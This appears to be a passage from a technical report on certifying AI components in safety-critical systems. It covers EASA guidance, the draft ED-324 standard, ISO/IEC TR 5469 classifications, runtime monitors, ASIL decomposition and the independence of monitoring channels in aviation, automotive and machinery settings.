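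The larger change is in legal form. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* cites regulatory specialists at the training company CAE, who explain that the proposal sets general, technology-independent requirements and does not amend the rules of each aviation sector. The proposal was open for comment for three months, according to Unmanned Airspace. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to carry the framework into the sector rules. In September 2026, Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* described EASA as moving toward domain-specific requirements, so that work was apparently still unfinished.

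EASA is expanding the concept paper. The proposed Issue 03, dated 3 June, adds a level 0 for AI that gathers or analyses information without interacting directly with a user or feeding into decisions (EASA, 2026). It also adds level 3 systems, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and knowledge (EASA, 2026). EASA opened the draft to comments until 12 August. Symbolic AI could complicate the boundary between AI and conventional parts, because a rule-based program can count as AI without containing a trained model.

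EASA mentions no change to the limits on integrity levels in its public summaries of the NPA and Issue 03. A team designing a constituent in December 2026 should therefore still plan for level C at most and confirm the limit with EASA before the architecture depends on it.

### The unfinished standard

Industry is writing a more detailed standard for the same lifecycle. EUROCAE, the European aviation standards organisation, calls it ED-324, and its American partner, SAE International, calls it ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* describes it as the first international standard for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment.

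The standard, ED-324, was still unpublished in late October 2026. EUROCAE's page for its WG-114 working group listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December. The group had earlier aimed for June. The supporting information and worked use cases are due in mid-2027, so early users may have the requirements for about six months before they have the examples.

According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the seventh draft, the standard's first issue covers only supervised models that stop learning before deployment and have an integrity level no higher than C. The applicant still performs the functional hazard assessment, and if it calls for a higher level, the standard does not apply. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, which helps to explain the standard's delay.

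The draft standard and EASA's 2024 paper agree on aircraft but differ on air traffic management, where software assurance level 1 is the most demanding. The draft covers level 2 and the less demanding levels, but EASA's paper excludes levels 1 and 2. Unless one of them changes, a developer of ground equipment could follow the standard exactly and still be outside what EASA accepts.

### The Collins cruise-level adviser

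American experience comes more from individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins Aerospace, describe how that company obtained agreement from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, on a small neural network. The network recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot and replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computation.

Collins chose the function because the risk was low. The pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation, and the function is at level D, the lowest level with any safety effect. Collins described the network, its ODD, and the training data and process to the FAA, and provided test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on a method of compliance and recorded it in an issue paper, which the FAA uses to settle novel questions in a particular project.

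The network is a small component of a larger piece of software, but the FAA still required Collins to provide the full evidence for level D. This matches EASA's rule against lowering levels inside a constituent, although the two regulators reached this position separately.

The case shows that a neural network can pass through the existing American process, but it is weaker evidence about harder applications. Since a conventional algorithm already existed, engineers could presumably calculate the right answer for any input and compare it with the network's. The runway network has no conventional algorithm to check it against, so people have to label its images. A pilot also has plenty of time to notice a wrong altitude recommendation, but may not have as much time to notice a wrong position shortly before landing.

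### The FAA's objection to a process standard

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned that the draft standard emphasizes how developers build a model at the expense of evaluating the model they deploy. A team could follow every prescribed step for data and training and still end up with a poor network.

The FAA has proposed six characteristics of the trained model for applicants to write requirements on:

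- precision, or how closely the outputs match the expected values in the data;
- behaviour, both inside the ODD and outside it;
- the expected error when the model makes predictions;
- the statistical confidence in its outputs;
- sensitivity, or how much the output changes when the input changes slightly;
- completeness of the data over the range of valid inputs.

For the runway network, a sensitivity requirement might limit how far the detected corners can move when the image becomes one percent brighter. The applicant would have to demonstrate that the deployed system meets this limit, however its weights were produced.

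The objection is serious because a trained model's quality depends heavily on its data, and no checklist can guarantee that the data was good. But the European approach also considers performance. EASA requires performance measurements on the implemented model, and wants metrics from which applicants can estimate the probability of each relevant failure mode. Conventional safety assessments assign no such probability to software. SAE International and EUROCAE also presented their draft to the FAA as performance-based. The disagreement seems to be mostly about emphasis, at least at levels C and D.

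Measurements cannot replace process evidence. The FAA's last characteristic, completeness, depends on how the developers gathered their data. If every test image comes from a dry runway, excellent precision and sensitivity scores do not show how the network will handle a wet one, so someone has to examine the collection process to find the gap. Until the regulators agree, Bezzecchi and colleagues advise companies to build AI components in a modular way that can satisfy whichever regulator's requirement is stricter. For the landing aid, that means keeping both the training records and a full set of measurements on the implemented network.

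### How the boundary differs from the automotive one

Aircraft developers and car makers both apply an ordinary software standard to the routine that resizes a camera image, DO-178C for aircraft and ISO 26262 for cars. Both industries also group the routine with the model, in a constituent in aviation and in an AI system under ISO/PAS 8800, so the two hierarchies are more alike than their terms suggest. However, aviation treats the constituent as a single unit for assurance, with one ODD and no reductions in assurance level inside it, whereas ISO/PAS 8800 lets the governing standard change from one component to the next.

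The aviation choice makes interactions easier to manage. Changing the resizing routine also changes the constituent, so its developers have to consider the effect on the network. The safety engineers also receive one performance figure for the function they care about, estimating the aircraft's position relative to the runway, and don't have to derive it from separate figures for image quality, corner detection and geometry.

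Including conventional code in the constituent creates extra work on that code. If the constituent is at level C, a trivial formatting routine inside it is at level C too, and a small correction can mean repeating tests of the whole constituent. Designers therefore have a reason to keep the constituent small and leave out code that the model does not need.

The automotive choice makes reuse easier. A supplier can develop one image-preparation component under ISO 26262 and sell it for use with several networks, and a car maker can replace the network without re-examining all the evidence for that component's code. However, the car maker is responsible for the combination, because a supplier that does not have the network cannot test the two together.

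The draft aviation standard from SAE International and EUROCAE may bring the two approaches closer. It distinguishes a constituent that contains several items from one that is only part of a single item. The second kind would suit a small network embedded in a flight-management program. The AI boundary then runs through a software item, so the developers have to identify which of its code exists to support the model and which belongs to the conventional program around it.

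## Classifying borderline parts, from learned monitors to simple trained models

Some parts are hard to classify as either AI or conventional elements. A monitor can contain a trained model, while a formula with three learned weights can be easier to check than most ordinary programs. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually cited as TR 5469, offers a way to classify such parts. It is a technical report, so it gives guidance rather than requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical national edition.

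TR 5469 classifies AI on two scales. The usage level describes what the AI does in relation to the safety function, and the technology class describes how far existing safety standards can be used to assure the AI.

The older standards gave little help with this. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) reports that IEC 61508 does not recommend AI at SIL 2 or above. That reading may be too broad, because TR 5469 gives the entry's title as "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", and fault correction is only one use of AI. The entry is also under review.

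### Usage levels

One of the worked examples in TR 5469 is a robot that carries materials around a warehouse. A neural network turns camera images into a depth image, and a conventional program stops the motor if something is too close. The table defines the six levels and illustrates them with this kind of robot.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **A1** | Works inside the safety-related system, where it can make automated decisions | The depth network, whose output determines when the robot stops |
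| **A2** | Works inside the safety-related system but cannot make automated decisions | A model that estimates brake wear and reports it to technicians |
| **B1** | Helps only during development, and the resulting function can make automated decisions | A tool that writes code for the stopping function |
| **B2** | Helps only during development, and the resulting function cannot make automated decisions | A tool that writes code for a brake-wear display |
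| **C** | Has no part in the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A route planner that takes the robot past people more often, so that it has to stop more often |
| **D** | Has no part in the safety function and cannot affect it, because the design keeps them apart | A stock-counting model in an isolated partition of the robot's computer |

Level C also includes AI that reduces risk further, provided the risk would still be acceptable if the AI failed. At every level except D, the model must finish learning before the system enters service.

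The line between C and D can be hard to draw. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) presents an AI system for ships that take on compressed hydrogen. If hydrogen leaks, the system estimates the leak rate and forecasts how the gas will spread, so operators can act early. A separate conventional system shuts everything down when the gas reaches its lower flammability limit, about 4% in air.

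The researchers assign the AI to level D because the shutdown works without it. But they also want the forecasts to help operators avoid shutdowns, and TR 5469 lists AI that raises or lowers the demand on a safety system as an example of level C, so level C seems the better fit. The choice matters because level D would let the team rely on existing standards and keep updating the models in service.

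### Technology classes

AI technology belongs to Class I if engineers can develop and review it under existing functional safety standards. An example is a linear formula whose weights an engineer chose by hand.

Class II covers technology that existing standards can only partly assure, but for which engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk enough. The robot's depth network is in this class. Its developers choose the properties they need, such as robustness to disturbed images, and find methods and acceptance criteria for each one. They do this for the data, the training and the finished network's outputs. In a similar example for a car, two people label each training image independently, and a third also labels a random 10%.

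Technology is in Class III if existing standards cannot assure it and nobody can identify additional methods that would. A large language model that decides whether the robot may enter an area with people in it would probably be in this class.

Existing standards are enough for Class I at any usage level, and for any class at usage level D. Class II at the other levels needs existing risk reduction concepts plus a set of requirements suited to the application. For Class III at those levels, ISO and IEC knew of no adequate set of methods in January 2024.

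One component can contain elements of different classes, so engineers should split it into its elements before classifying them. For example, the library that multiplies a network's weights can be in Class I even though the network is in Class II.

The boundary between Classes II and III depends heavily on judgement. TR 5469 places both example networks in Class II because methods are available for the properties they need, but it reports no results from applying those methods. A team can therefore put a network in Class II at the start of a project and discover later that the evidence is insufficient.

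### A learned detector used as a monitor

Suppose the depth network's training images all show a well-lit warehouse. A second network, an out-of-distribution detector, scores how much each new image differs from the training images, and the robot stops if the score exceeds a threshold. Engineers use a trained detector here because an image has so many pixels, in so many possible combinations, that simple limits such as a minimum brightness are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data.

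The detector is normally in Class II, although the code that compares the score with the threshold is in Class I. The detector's usage level is A1 because it can stop the robot without human intervention. If it only recorded unusual images for technicians to examine later, A2 would fit.

Under TR 5469, the developers of a monitor should consider which faults it detects, how those faults become visible during operation, how well it performs compared with other monitors, and what happens after it detects a fault. If the monitor uses AI, they must also justify its independence from the network it checks. Separate code alone does not establish independence, because two networks trained on the same images can fail on the same inputs.

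Sources disagree on whether a trained monitor is acceptable at all. TR 5469 allows it, while Bloomfield and colleagues consider it reasonable to keep machine learning out of such checks. How much evidence a trained detector needs should depend on what relies on it. Flehmig and colleagues, for example, propose checking for unfamiliar inputs, but their emergency shutdown does not depend on that check. They argue that a fault in the check could cause unnecessary action but would not compromise safety.

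### A confidence score from the model itself

Many networks output a confidence score with each answer. The depth network might output 99% confidence that the floor ahead is empty, and a designer might propose a rule that stops the robot whenever the confidence falls below 95%. The rule is ordinary code and belongs to Class I. The score comes from the same weights as the answer, so it has the network's class and usage level, here Class II and A1.

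The developers first have to calibrate the score. If the network reports 99% confidence on 1,000 test images, it should be wrong on about 10 of them. If it is wrong on 80, the score is far too high. Good calibration on the test images may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. TR 5469 warns that classifiers often fail silently, giving wrong answers with high confidence, and that small disturbances to ordinary images can cause this.

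Developers can make the score less dependent on one model by training several networks and measuring how much they disagree, or by adding an "uncertainty wrapper", a separate component that estimates how reliable each decision is. These methods need their own evidence, since the additional models may have learned from the same unrepresentative data.

How much credit a safety case can take for the score is still disputed. TR 5469 accepts graceful degradation, a switch to reduced operation, when a model becomes less certain. This is sensible as an extra precaution, but a safety case that treats the score as an independent monitor counts the same network twice, and a single training error could corrupt both the network's output and the score.

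### A small model that people can fully analyse

A trained model can belong to Class I if engineers analyse and verify its parameters after training. Suppose a team fits a formula to a robot's braking tests and obtains a stopping distance, in metres, of 0.2 + 0.9 × speed + 0.001 × load, with speed in metres per second and load in kilograms. The robot travels at up to 2 metres per second and carries up to 500 kilograms, so the longest distance the formula can give is 0.2 + 1.8 + 0.5, or 2.5 metres. Because both coefficients are positive, a higher speed or heavier load never produces a shorter estimate.

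This analysis shows what the formula does, but the engineers also need to know whether it is correct. Braking distance grows roughly with the square of the speed, so a straight-line fit tends to predict too short a distance at the highest speeds, where a mistake is most dangerous. The average error over all the tests could hide this problem. An engineer who knows the physics would find it and add a squared term or a safety margin. Once the team has validated the formula, it can follow the ordinary safety lifecycle, including traceable requirements and tests of the code.

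Nobody has settled how small a model must be to count as a conventional element. TR 5469 sets no maximum number of weights and notes that even decision trees, reputed to be easy to explain, quickly become too complex to understand in real applications. A more useful test than size is whether an engineer can justify every parameter, and the behaviour of the whole model, without relying on its test score.

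### A lookup table generated by a neural network

A neural network can also run before the product ships. Suppose the network calculates a safe speed for each combination of load, floor slope and distance to the nearest obstacle. Engineers store the results in a table, and the robot only reads the table. The network's usage level is B1 because it is used during development and the finished function acts automatically.

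The table's class depends on how well engineers can check it. With 20 steps for each of the three inputs, it has 8,000 entries. A physics simulation could test every entry, and a short program could confirm that the safe speed never rises as the load increases. This would support putting the table in Class I. TR 5469 similarly allows people to extract knowledge from a model and reimplement it as traditional software. The engineers would still have to verify the code that reads the table and calculates values between entries.

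With six inputs, the table would have 64 million entries. If the team could check only a sample, confidence in the other entries would depend on the network's training. Class II would then be more appropriate, and the safety case would need evidence about the training data even though no network runs on the robot.

A developer could object that a table is just data, like the many tables in conventional programs. An assessor could reply that training produced the table's behaviour, which for a road vehicle is a reason to consider the AI-specific process under ISO/PAS 8800. Both descriptions are accurate. Because the file format does not determine whether the table is an AI element, the safety case should state whether the team verified the table independently.

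### An AI tool used only in development

An engineer might use an AI coding tool, which is at level B1, to write the program that stops the robot. If the tool is a large language model, it is hard to place above Class III, because nobody can review its weights or show under existing standards that it always writes correct code. On a strict reading of TR 5469, the engineer would then have no accepted way to use it.

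Conventional practice suggests a more workable approach. IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 require developers to assess how an error in a tool could affect the product, and to qualify some of their tools. If people fully review and test the stopping program, the safety case can rest on that work whether a person or a tool wrote the code. An error the tool introduces is then dangerous only if both the review and the tests miss it.

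This protection weakens when AI does the checking. A tool that writes both the program and its tests may make the same mistake about a requirement in both, so that the incorrect program passes. A tool that suggests test scenarios can leave out a dangerous one, and the omission is harder to notice than a faulty line of code. This tool's usage level is also debatable, because the definitions of B1 and B2 depend on whether the finished function makes decisions, not on how much the engineers rely on the tool.

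Tools that build or test a model also need attention. TR 5469 distinguishes TensorFlow, which developers use for training, from TensorRT, which converts a trained model into the form that runs in the product. It describes TensorRT as certified. A team that uses a simulator for validation should check that the simulator suits the purpose, can reveal faults, works correctly and reproduces real measurements accurately.

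### Why a trained monitor does not end the argument

Engineers can complete one line of the safety argument for a conventional monitor by checking all of its code against a specification. For the robot's distance check, they still have to show that the sensor works and that the chosen distance is safe, but they don't have to determine what the program learned.

The developers of a trained monitor need evidence about its data, its error rate and its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. They had hoped that using the monitor would let them provide less of this same kind of evidence for the main network. A third network added to check the monitor would need it too.

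The two networks can also fail together. Suppose the depth network misses an obstacle in 1 of every 100 images that contain one, and the detector misses 1 in 100 of the depth network's mistakes. Together they miss an obstacle in 1 of every 10,000 such images. But the detector's miss rate has to be measured on images where the depth network fails. If both networks were trained only on images of dry floors, and reflections on a wet floor cause most of the depth network's mistakes, the detector may miss nearly all of them. The combined rate would then stay close to 1 in 100.

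TR 5469 suggests reducing this risk by using different teams, labelling rules, training data and sensors. It also suggests using simulation to demonstrate that redundant networks have no common causes of failure. This is hard to demonstrate by simulation, because a simulation can only test the situations its designers thought to include.

Evidence for one version of a monitor may not apply to a retrained version, even if the dataset is identical. In *ISO/IEC DTR 5469 out for review*, Ladkin (2022) objected to the draft of TR 5469 and cited research showing that networks can behave differently when only the order of the training data changes. Commenting on the published report in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) still called the verification of machine-learning subsystems an open question.

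A trained monitor can still be useful because it may recognise unfamiliar images that no simple program would catch. The designer can add a conventional limit, such as a maximum speed low enough for the robot to stop safely. The monitor then provides extra protection, but the safety argument does not have to depend on it. Without such a limit, the safety case has to include AI-specific evidence for both networks.

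### The successor to TR 5469

ISO and IEC are developing a three-part technical specification, TS 22440, that will turn some of this guidance into requirements. Part 1 will contain the requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. They started it as a single document, then registered Part 1 as a separate project on 6 May 2024. According to the ISO/IEC project record, the comment period for the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026. In October 2026, Flehmig and colleagues still described the series as a committee draft under development.

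TR 5469 describes properties, risk factors, methods and processes. Part 1 will set requirements for all of these, and for terminology, techniques and architectures, according to DIN's project notice *Artificial intelligence*. Developers will use it with the functional safety standard for their industry. It will also cover AI that helps verify safety functions, whereas the scope of TR 5469 mentions only design and development. This could help clarify the position of AI testing tools.

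BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* for Part 2 says that AI specialists and functional safety specialists are writing the series in a joint working group. Kindermann (2025), head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, described the group's direction in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, before it met in Sydney in October 2025. Kindermann wanted AI developers to manage requirements and configurations properly and to provide solid proof that a concept is valid, not just a good demonstration.

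The technology class may soon matter more, because the draft third edition of IEC 61508 makes the extra requirements of TS 22440 depend on the class of the AI software.

### Safety components in EU machinery law

European Union law classifies parts by a different test. Under the 2024 text of the AI Act, a safety component is a part that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers property or people's health and safety. An AI safety component is high-risk if it belongs to a product that falls under certain EU product laws and needs an independent assessment.

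The Machinery Regulation defines safety components more narrowly, as parts that manufacturers sell separately to fulfil a safety function, that endanger people if they fail, and that the machine does not need for its ordinary work. It also covers machine-learning safety systems built into a machine.

Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, explain that a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a national authority, must assess safety components that use machine learning. The body can examine a sample product, the manufacturer's quality system or each individual unit. The AI Act adds its own checks, in which the body may request access to the datasets and the model. Locherer and colleagues warn that there may be too few notified bodies for this work.

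Locherer and colleagues point out that neither law explains the Machinery Regulation's term "self-evolving behaviour". A frozen network evolved during training but does not change in service. They treat machine-learning safety components in general as covered, so a manufacturer who wants to exclude a frozen network should get a legal opinion first.

The system's architecture can change the depth network's legal class. If the network determines when the robot stops, it fulfils a safety function. If a laser scanner with a conventional controller does this instead and the network only plans routes, the network no longer fulfils a safety function. It should then not count as a safety component under the AI Act, provided its failure cannot endanger anyone.

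The manufacturer has to show that the scanner provides enough protection whatever the network does. If the scanner sweeps only at ankle height, and the robot relies on the network to notice a person leaning into its path, the network still has a safety function. Conversely, if a conventional program plans the routes and a trained monitor triggers the emergency stop, the monitor is the safety component.

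The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. A manufacturer could therefore need a notified body under the Machinery Regulation about eighteen months before that later date. Locherer and colleagues base their account on the 2024 text of the AI Act, so manufacturers should check how the amended Act treats machinery before choosing an assessment route.

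## Sharing safety requirements between the AI element and its monitor

After classifying the parts, engineers decide which part must meet each safety requirement. If they cannot show that the AI element meets a requirement, they can assign that requirement to a conventional monitor, provided the monitor can prevent the harm whatever the AI element outputs. In the distance-keeping car, the radar braking program monitors the camera-based distance network. In this example, the hazard analysis has rated a collision with the vehicle in front at ASIL D.

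The safety requirement is that the car must always be able to stop before it reaches the vehicle in front. The developers can't show this for the network at ASIL D, so they restate the requirement in terms of the radar distance and the car's own speed, which they can measure without the network. They then look for an action that restores safety however wrong the network is, in this case braking. They allocate the requirement to the radar, the program and the brakes, and design the brake controller so that a command from the program overrides any command based on the network's estimate. They leave the network with the requirements whose violation is only a nuisance, such as holding a comfortable gap in slow traffic.

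### The actuator/monitor pattern

Skoglund and colleagues call this arrangement the actuator/monitor pattern and use it for their battery estimator. The actuator, here the network, is the complex component that does the work in normal operation. Both the actuator and the monitor receive input signals, and the monitor blocks the actuator's output if that output leaves a safe range.

Like every architecture that relies on a monitor, the pattern works only if the monitor can intervene in every hazardous failure mode of the complex component, and early enough to prevent harm. Otherwise the complex component must still meet part of the safety requirement.

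The radar program only partly meets the condition. It protects the car when the network overestimates the distance. If the network underestimates the distance, the car may brake hard when the motorway ahead is clear, and the driver behind may run into it. The program can only add braking, so it can't prevent this, and the requirement not to brake hard without cause stays with the network. The designers could extend the program to block hard braking unless the radar also reports an obstacle. But it would also cancel correct hard braking whenever the camera detected an obstacle that the radar missed, which could be worse than the failure the extension was meant to prevent.

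### Fallback controllers and runtime assurance

Blocking an output is enough when the system is safe without it. The landing aid, for example, can blank its display because the pilot is still flying the aircraft. But an automated car on a motorway needs some component to keep steering and braking after the monitor rejects the network's output.

The Simplex architecture has a high-performance controller, a simpler controller that engineers can assure to a high level, and logic that switches from one to the other. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name to 1998 work by Seto and colleagues, and the idea of "using simplicity to control complexity" to Sha's 2001 paper on aerospace systems.

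The logic has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still recover. A fallback that brakes at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared needs about 104 metres to stop from 25 metres per second (90 km/h), while emergency braking at 8 metres per second squared needs about 39. A gentler fallback therefore has to take over much earlier, so the network is in control less often.

Aviation uses the name runtime assurance for a more general version of the same architecture. The standards organisation ASTM International sets it out in ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), also known as F3269, which it wrote mainly for unmanned aircraft. The standard applies to any "complex function" that developers haven't assured by accepted aviation practices, such as a neural network. Four assured components surround this function:

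- an input manager, which checks incoming data before the other components use it;
- a safety monitor, which looks for dangerous behaviour;
- one or more recovery functions, which can keep the aircraft safe;
- a switch, which passes on the output that the monitor selects.

In ASTM's main example, a system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground, the complex function is the pilot rather than software. When an impact is imminent, an autopilot takes control, flies a recovery manoeuvre and returns control once the aircraft is clear of the terrain. The US Air Force has fitted a system of this kind to its F-16s.

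ASTM defines the coverage of the whole system as the set of situations in which at least one monitor can detect the misbehaviour and at least one recovery function can deal with it. Suppose a drone's monitor can detect a dangerous descent at any height, but its recovery manoeuvre needs 30 metres. At 20 metres the monitor detects the descent and the drone still crashes, so the coverage stops at 30 metres. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that designers must either find a recovery function for the lower heights or prohibit flight there. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) presents the architecture as a way to ensure that unexpected behaviour in a learned component does not affect safety, but this holds only within the coverage.

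Runtime assurance doesn't remove the need for a high integrity level. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the components that bound the complex function need the level that the function would otherwise have needed. If that is level A, the monitor, the switch and the recovery function must all be level A. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) cites aircraft guidelines under which a level C operational channel and a level A monitor can form a level A system. In principle, using AI only in the operational channel would respect EASA's initial limit of level C for AI.

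### ASIL decomposition

In ASIL decomposition under ISO 26262, engineers replace one safety requirement with two redundant ones, allocate them to independent elements, and may then lower the ASIL of one or both. The standard permits only these splits:

| Original requirement | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| **ASIL D** | D(D) + QM(D), C(D) + A(D), or B(D) + B(D) |
| **ASIL C** | C(C) + QM(C), or B(C) + A(C) |
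| **ASIL B** | B(B) + QM(B), or A(B) + A(B) |
| **ASIL A** | A(A) + QM(A) |

The letter in brackets is the ASIL of the original requirement. With D(D) + QM(D), the radar monitor must meet the requirement at ASIL D, and the network needs only ordinary quality management. This split is attractive for an AI element because nobody has to show that the network meets an ASIL.

A network rated QM(D) still has a safety requirement, which its developers fulfil under their normal quality process. They have to integrate and test the combined system at ASIL D, and the targets for random hardware failures don't change. As with the hands-off driving feature, an ISO 21448 analysis can show that the network needs the AI-specific process despite its QM label.

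ISO 26262 requires each of the two new requirements to satisfy the original one by itself. A monitor that prevents collisions only above 30 km/h doesn't do this, so the network would keep the ASIL D requirement at lower speeds.

The two elements must also be sufficiently independent. Engineers have to show that no plausible single cause can make both violate the requirement, and that a failure in one can't spread to the other. Without that evidence, the split is invalid and both elements stay at ASIL D. Engineers therefore can't wait until the end of the project to check independence, because the network can't be given QM(D) without it.

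The table also limits what a weaker monitor can achieve. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) suggests pairing an AI component responsible for an ASIL D function with a monitor verified to a lower level, such as ASIL B. But if the monitor is at B(D), the AI component has to be at B(D) as well. Its developers would then need to argue that a trained network meets ASIL B, which they wanted to avoid by adding the monitor.

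### How many failures the monitor may miss

Because an ASIL is not a measured failure rate, safety engineers have to calculate separately how much risk remains when the network misjudges a distance. Suppose the network gives a hazardous output once in 1,000 hours, or 10⁻³ per hour, and the monitor misses 1% of these outputs. The remaining rate is

10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵ per hour,

or one in 100,000 hours. If the target is 10⁻⁸ per hour, the highest permissible miss rate is

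10⁻⁸ ÷ 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁵,

so the monitor may miss only one hazardous output in 100,000. A better network relaxes this figure in proportion. If the network's rate were 10⁻⁵ per hour, the monitor could miss one in 1,000.

As with the warehouse robot's detector, the monitor's miss rate has to be measured on the AI element's actual failures. Suppose the radar program misses 0.1% of obstacles in a general test. Ordinary cars account for 90% of the network's hazardous outputs, and the 0.1% figure holds for these. Motorcycles, which both the network and the radar handle poorly, account for the other 10%, and the radar misses 20% of them. The relevant miss rate is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%, roughly twenty times the general test result.

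Testing alone can hardly establish a very low miss rate. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of the network's failures, engineers need to see it catch about 300 independent failures without a miss. For a miss rate of 10⁻⁵ they need about 300,000, and a network that fails once in 1,000 hours would take 300 million hours to produce them. Simulation and deliberately corrupted images can supply failures much faster, but the engineers then have to argue that these resemble the failures on the road. If the monitor is simple, part of the evidence can come from analysing its program.

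### Time to react

Even a monitor that detects every failure cannot prevent a hazardous event if it reacts too late. ISO 26262 uses the term "fault tolerant time interval" for the time between a fault and the hazardous event that follows if nothing intervenes. ASTM requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor input to the end of the recovery.

The distance-keeping car is travelling at 25 metres per second towards a stationary vehicle. With the brakes fully on, it needs about 39 metres to stop. This illustrative budget lists the time that passes before the brakes are fully on.

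| Step | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| The radar takes and processes a reading | 50 ms | 1.25 m |
| Two further readings confirm the obstacle | 100 ms | 2.5 m |
| The program compares the distances and sends a command | 30 ms | 0.75 m |
| Brake pressure builds up | 220 ms | 5.5 m |
| **Total** | **400 ms** | **10 m** |

The program must therefore trigger at about 49 metres. If its designers forgot the delays and set the threshold at 39 metres, the car would hit the vehicle at about 45 km/h, even though the monitor detected the danger and the brakes worked correctly.

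ASTM deals with this by using two limits. The outer limit marks the boundary of safe behaviour, and a system that crosses it has failed. The monitor triggers at the inner limit, which leaves the system enough room to recover.

### The cost of false alarms

Designers can always catch more failures by making the monitor more sensitive. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) gives the extreme case of a monitor that warns about every input, which makes the network safe but its performance bad.

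False alarms can also be dangerous. Suppose the radar program brakes hard without reason once in 1,000 hours, and one in 1,000 of these events causes a rear-end collision. The monitor then causes 10⁻⁶ collisions per hour (10⁻³ × 10⁻³). That is a hundred times the 10⁻⁸ target for the failures it is meant to prevent, although the collisions may be less severe. Even this false-alarm rate is hard to achieve. A program that compares distances 20 times a second makes 72,000 comparisons an hour, so it can raise a false alarm in only about one of every 72 million.

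Confirming the obstacle with two more readings reduces false alarms, but the vehicle travels another 2.5 metres in the meantime. A milder response, such as a warning to the driver or gentle braking, makes each false alarm less harmful but needs more distance. The designers therefore have to choose the threshold, the delay and the response together. ASTM says the specification of the larger system should include an acceptable false-alarm rate, and advises designers to prevent rapid switching back and forth between the complex function and the recovery function.

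Littlewood and Rushby describe a false alarm with serious consequences. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls, and the aircraft was rolling at more than 40 degrees per second. As its designers had specified, a monitor treated this rate as implausible and therefore as a sign of a faulty data bus. It triggered a reset, which blanked the main flight displays for a while during the recovery.

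### How independence fails

A monitor is much less useful if one event can disable both it and the AI element. A shared sensor is the most obvious cause, but the two can also share the software that processes the sensor data. If a supplier merges the camera and radar measurements into one list of objects, and both the distance network and the braking program use that list, an error in the merging software affects both. Littlewood and Rushby mention the 2008 accident of an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, which resulted from a poor algorithm for removing spikes from sensor data. Using several different programs downstream would not have helped if they had all received the same bad values.

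Shared hardware is a problem even if the programs have nothing else in common. A power failure can stop both, and a network that occupies the processor for an extra 200 milliseconds can delay the braking program long enough for the vehicle to travel another 5 metres. The designers can put the braking program on its own processor, or reserve memory and computing time for it and test that the network can't use them.

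Engineers may also build the same assumption about the environment into both parts. The 39-metre stopping distance assumes a dry road. If the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared on a wet road, it needs 78 metres. A speed planner and a monitor that both use the dry-road figure will both act too late on that wet road, even if the radar measures distance accurately.

An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 had a flaw of this kind in its requirements. Two engines lost power although other tanks still held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling the fuel pumps calculated the right commands but couldn't send them. A separate device detected the low fuel level and generated a warning, but the aircraft's warning computer was designed to ignore that warning unless both fuel control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers did this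 to avoid false alarms. The system relied on the same mistaken idea of when a fuel control computer was healthy both to choose which one was in control and to decide whether to suppress the warning.

Tuning the monitor on the AI element's data can introduce the same blind spots in a less visible way, even if the monitor is an ordinary program. For example, if engineers set its threshold using the recordings that trained the network, and those recordings contain few motorcycles, the threshold may suit only cars.

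*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) shows how a safeguard can fail when it depends on incomplete data. The researchers ran 54 scenarios in CARLA, a driving simulator. The car completed all 54 safely with perfect information about its surroundings, but only 9 with learned perception. A correction based on the range of true situations that could lie behind each perceived one raised the number to 42. The researchers built this range from data, and their mathematical proof of safety assumed that it always included the true situation, which it did not in the other 12 scenarios.

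### The bound for a "possibly perfect" channel

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which engineers can multiply two probabilities without assuming that two channels fail independently. The case came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody claimed that it was free of faults, and its target was at most one failure in 1,000 demands. The secondary system was hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

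Let A be the complex channel and B the simple one. The probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand is *p*<sub>A</sub>, also called its probability of failure on demand, or pfd. The probability that B is imperfect, meaning that at least one demand exists on which it would fail, is *p*<sub>B</sub>. The bound is

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>.
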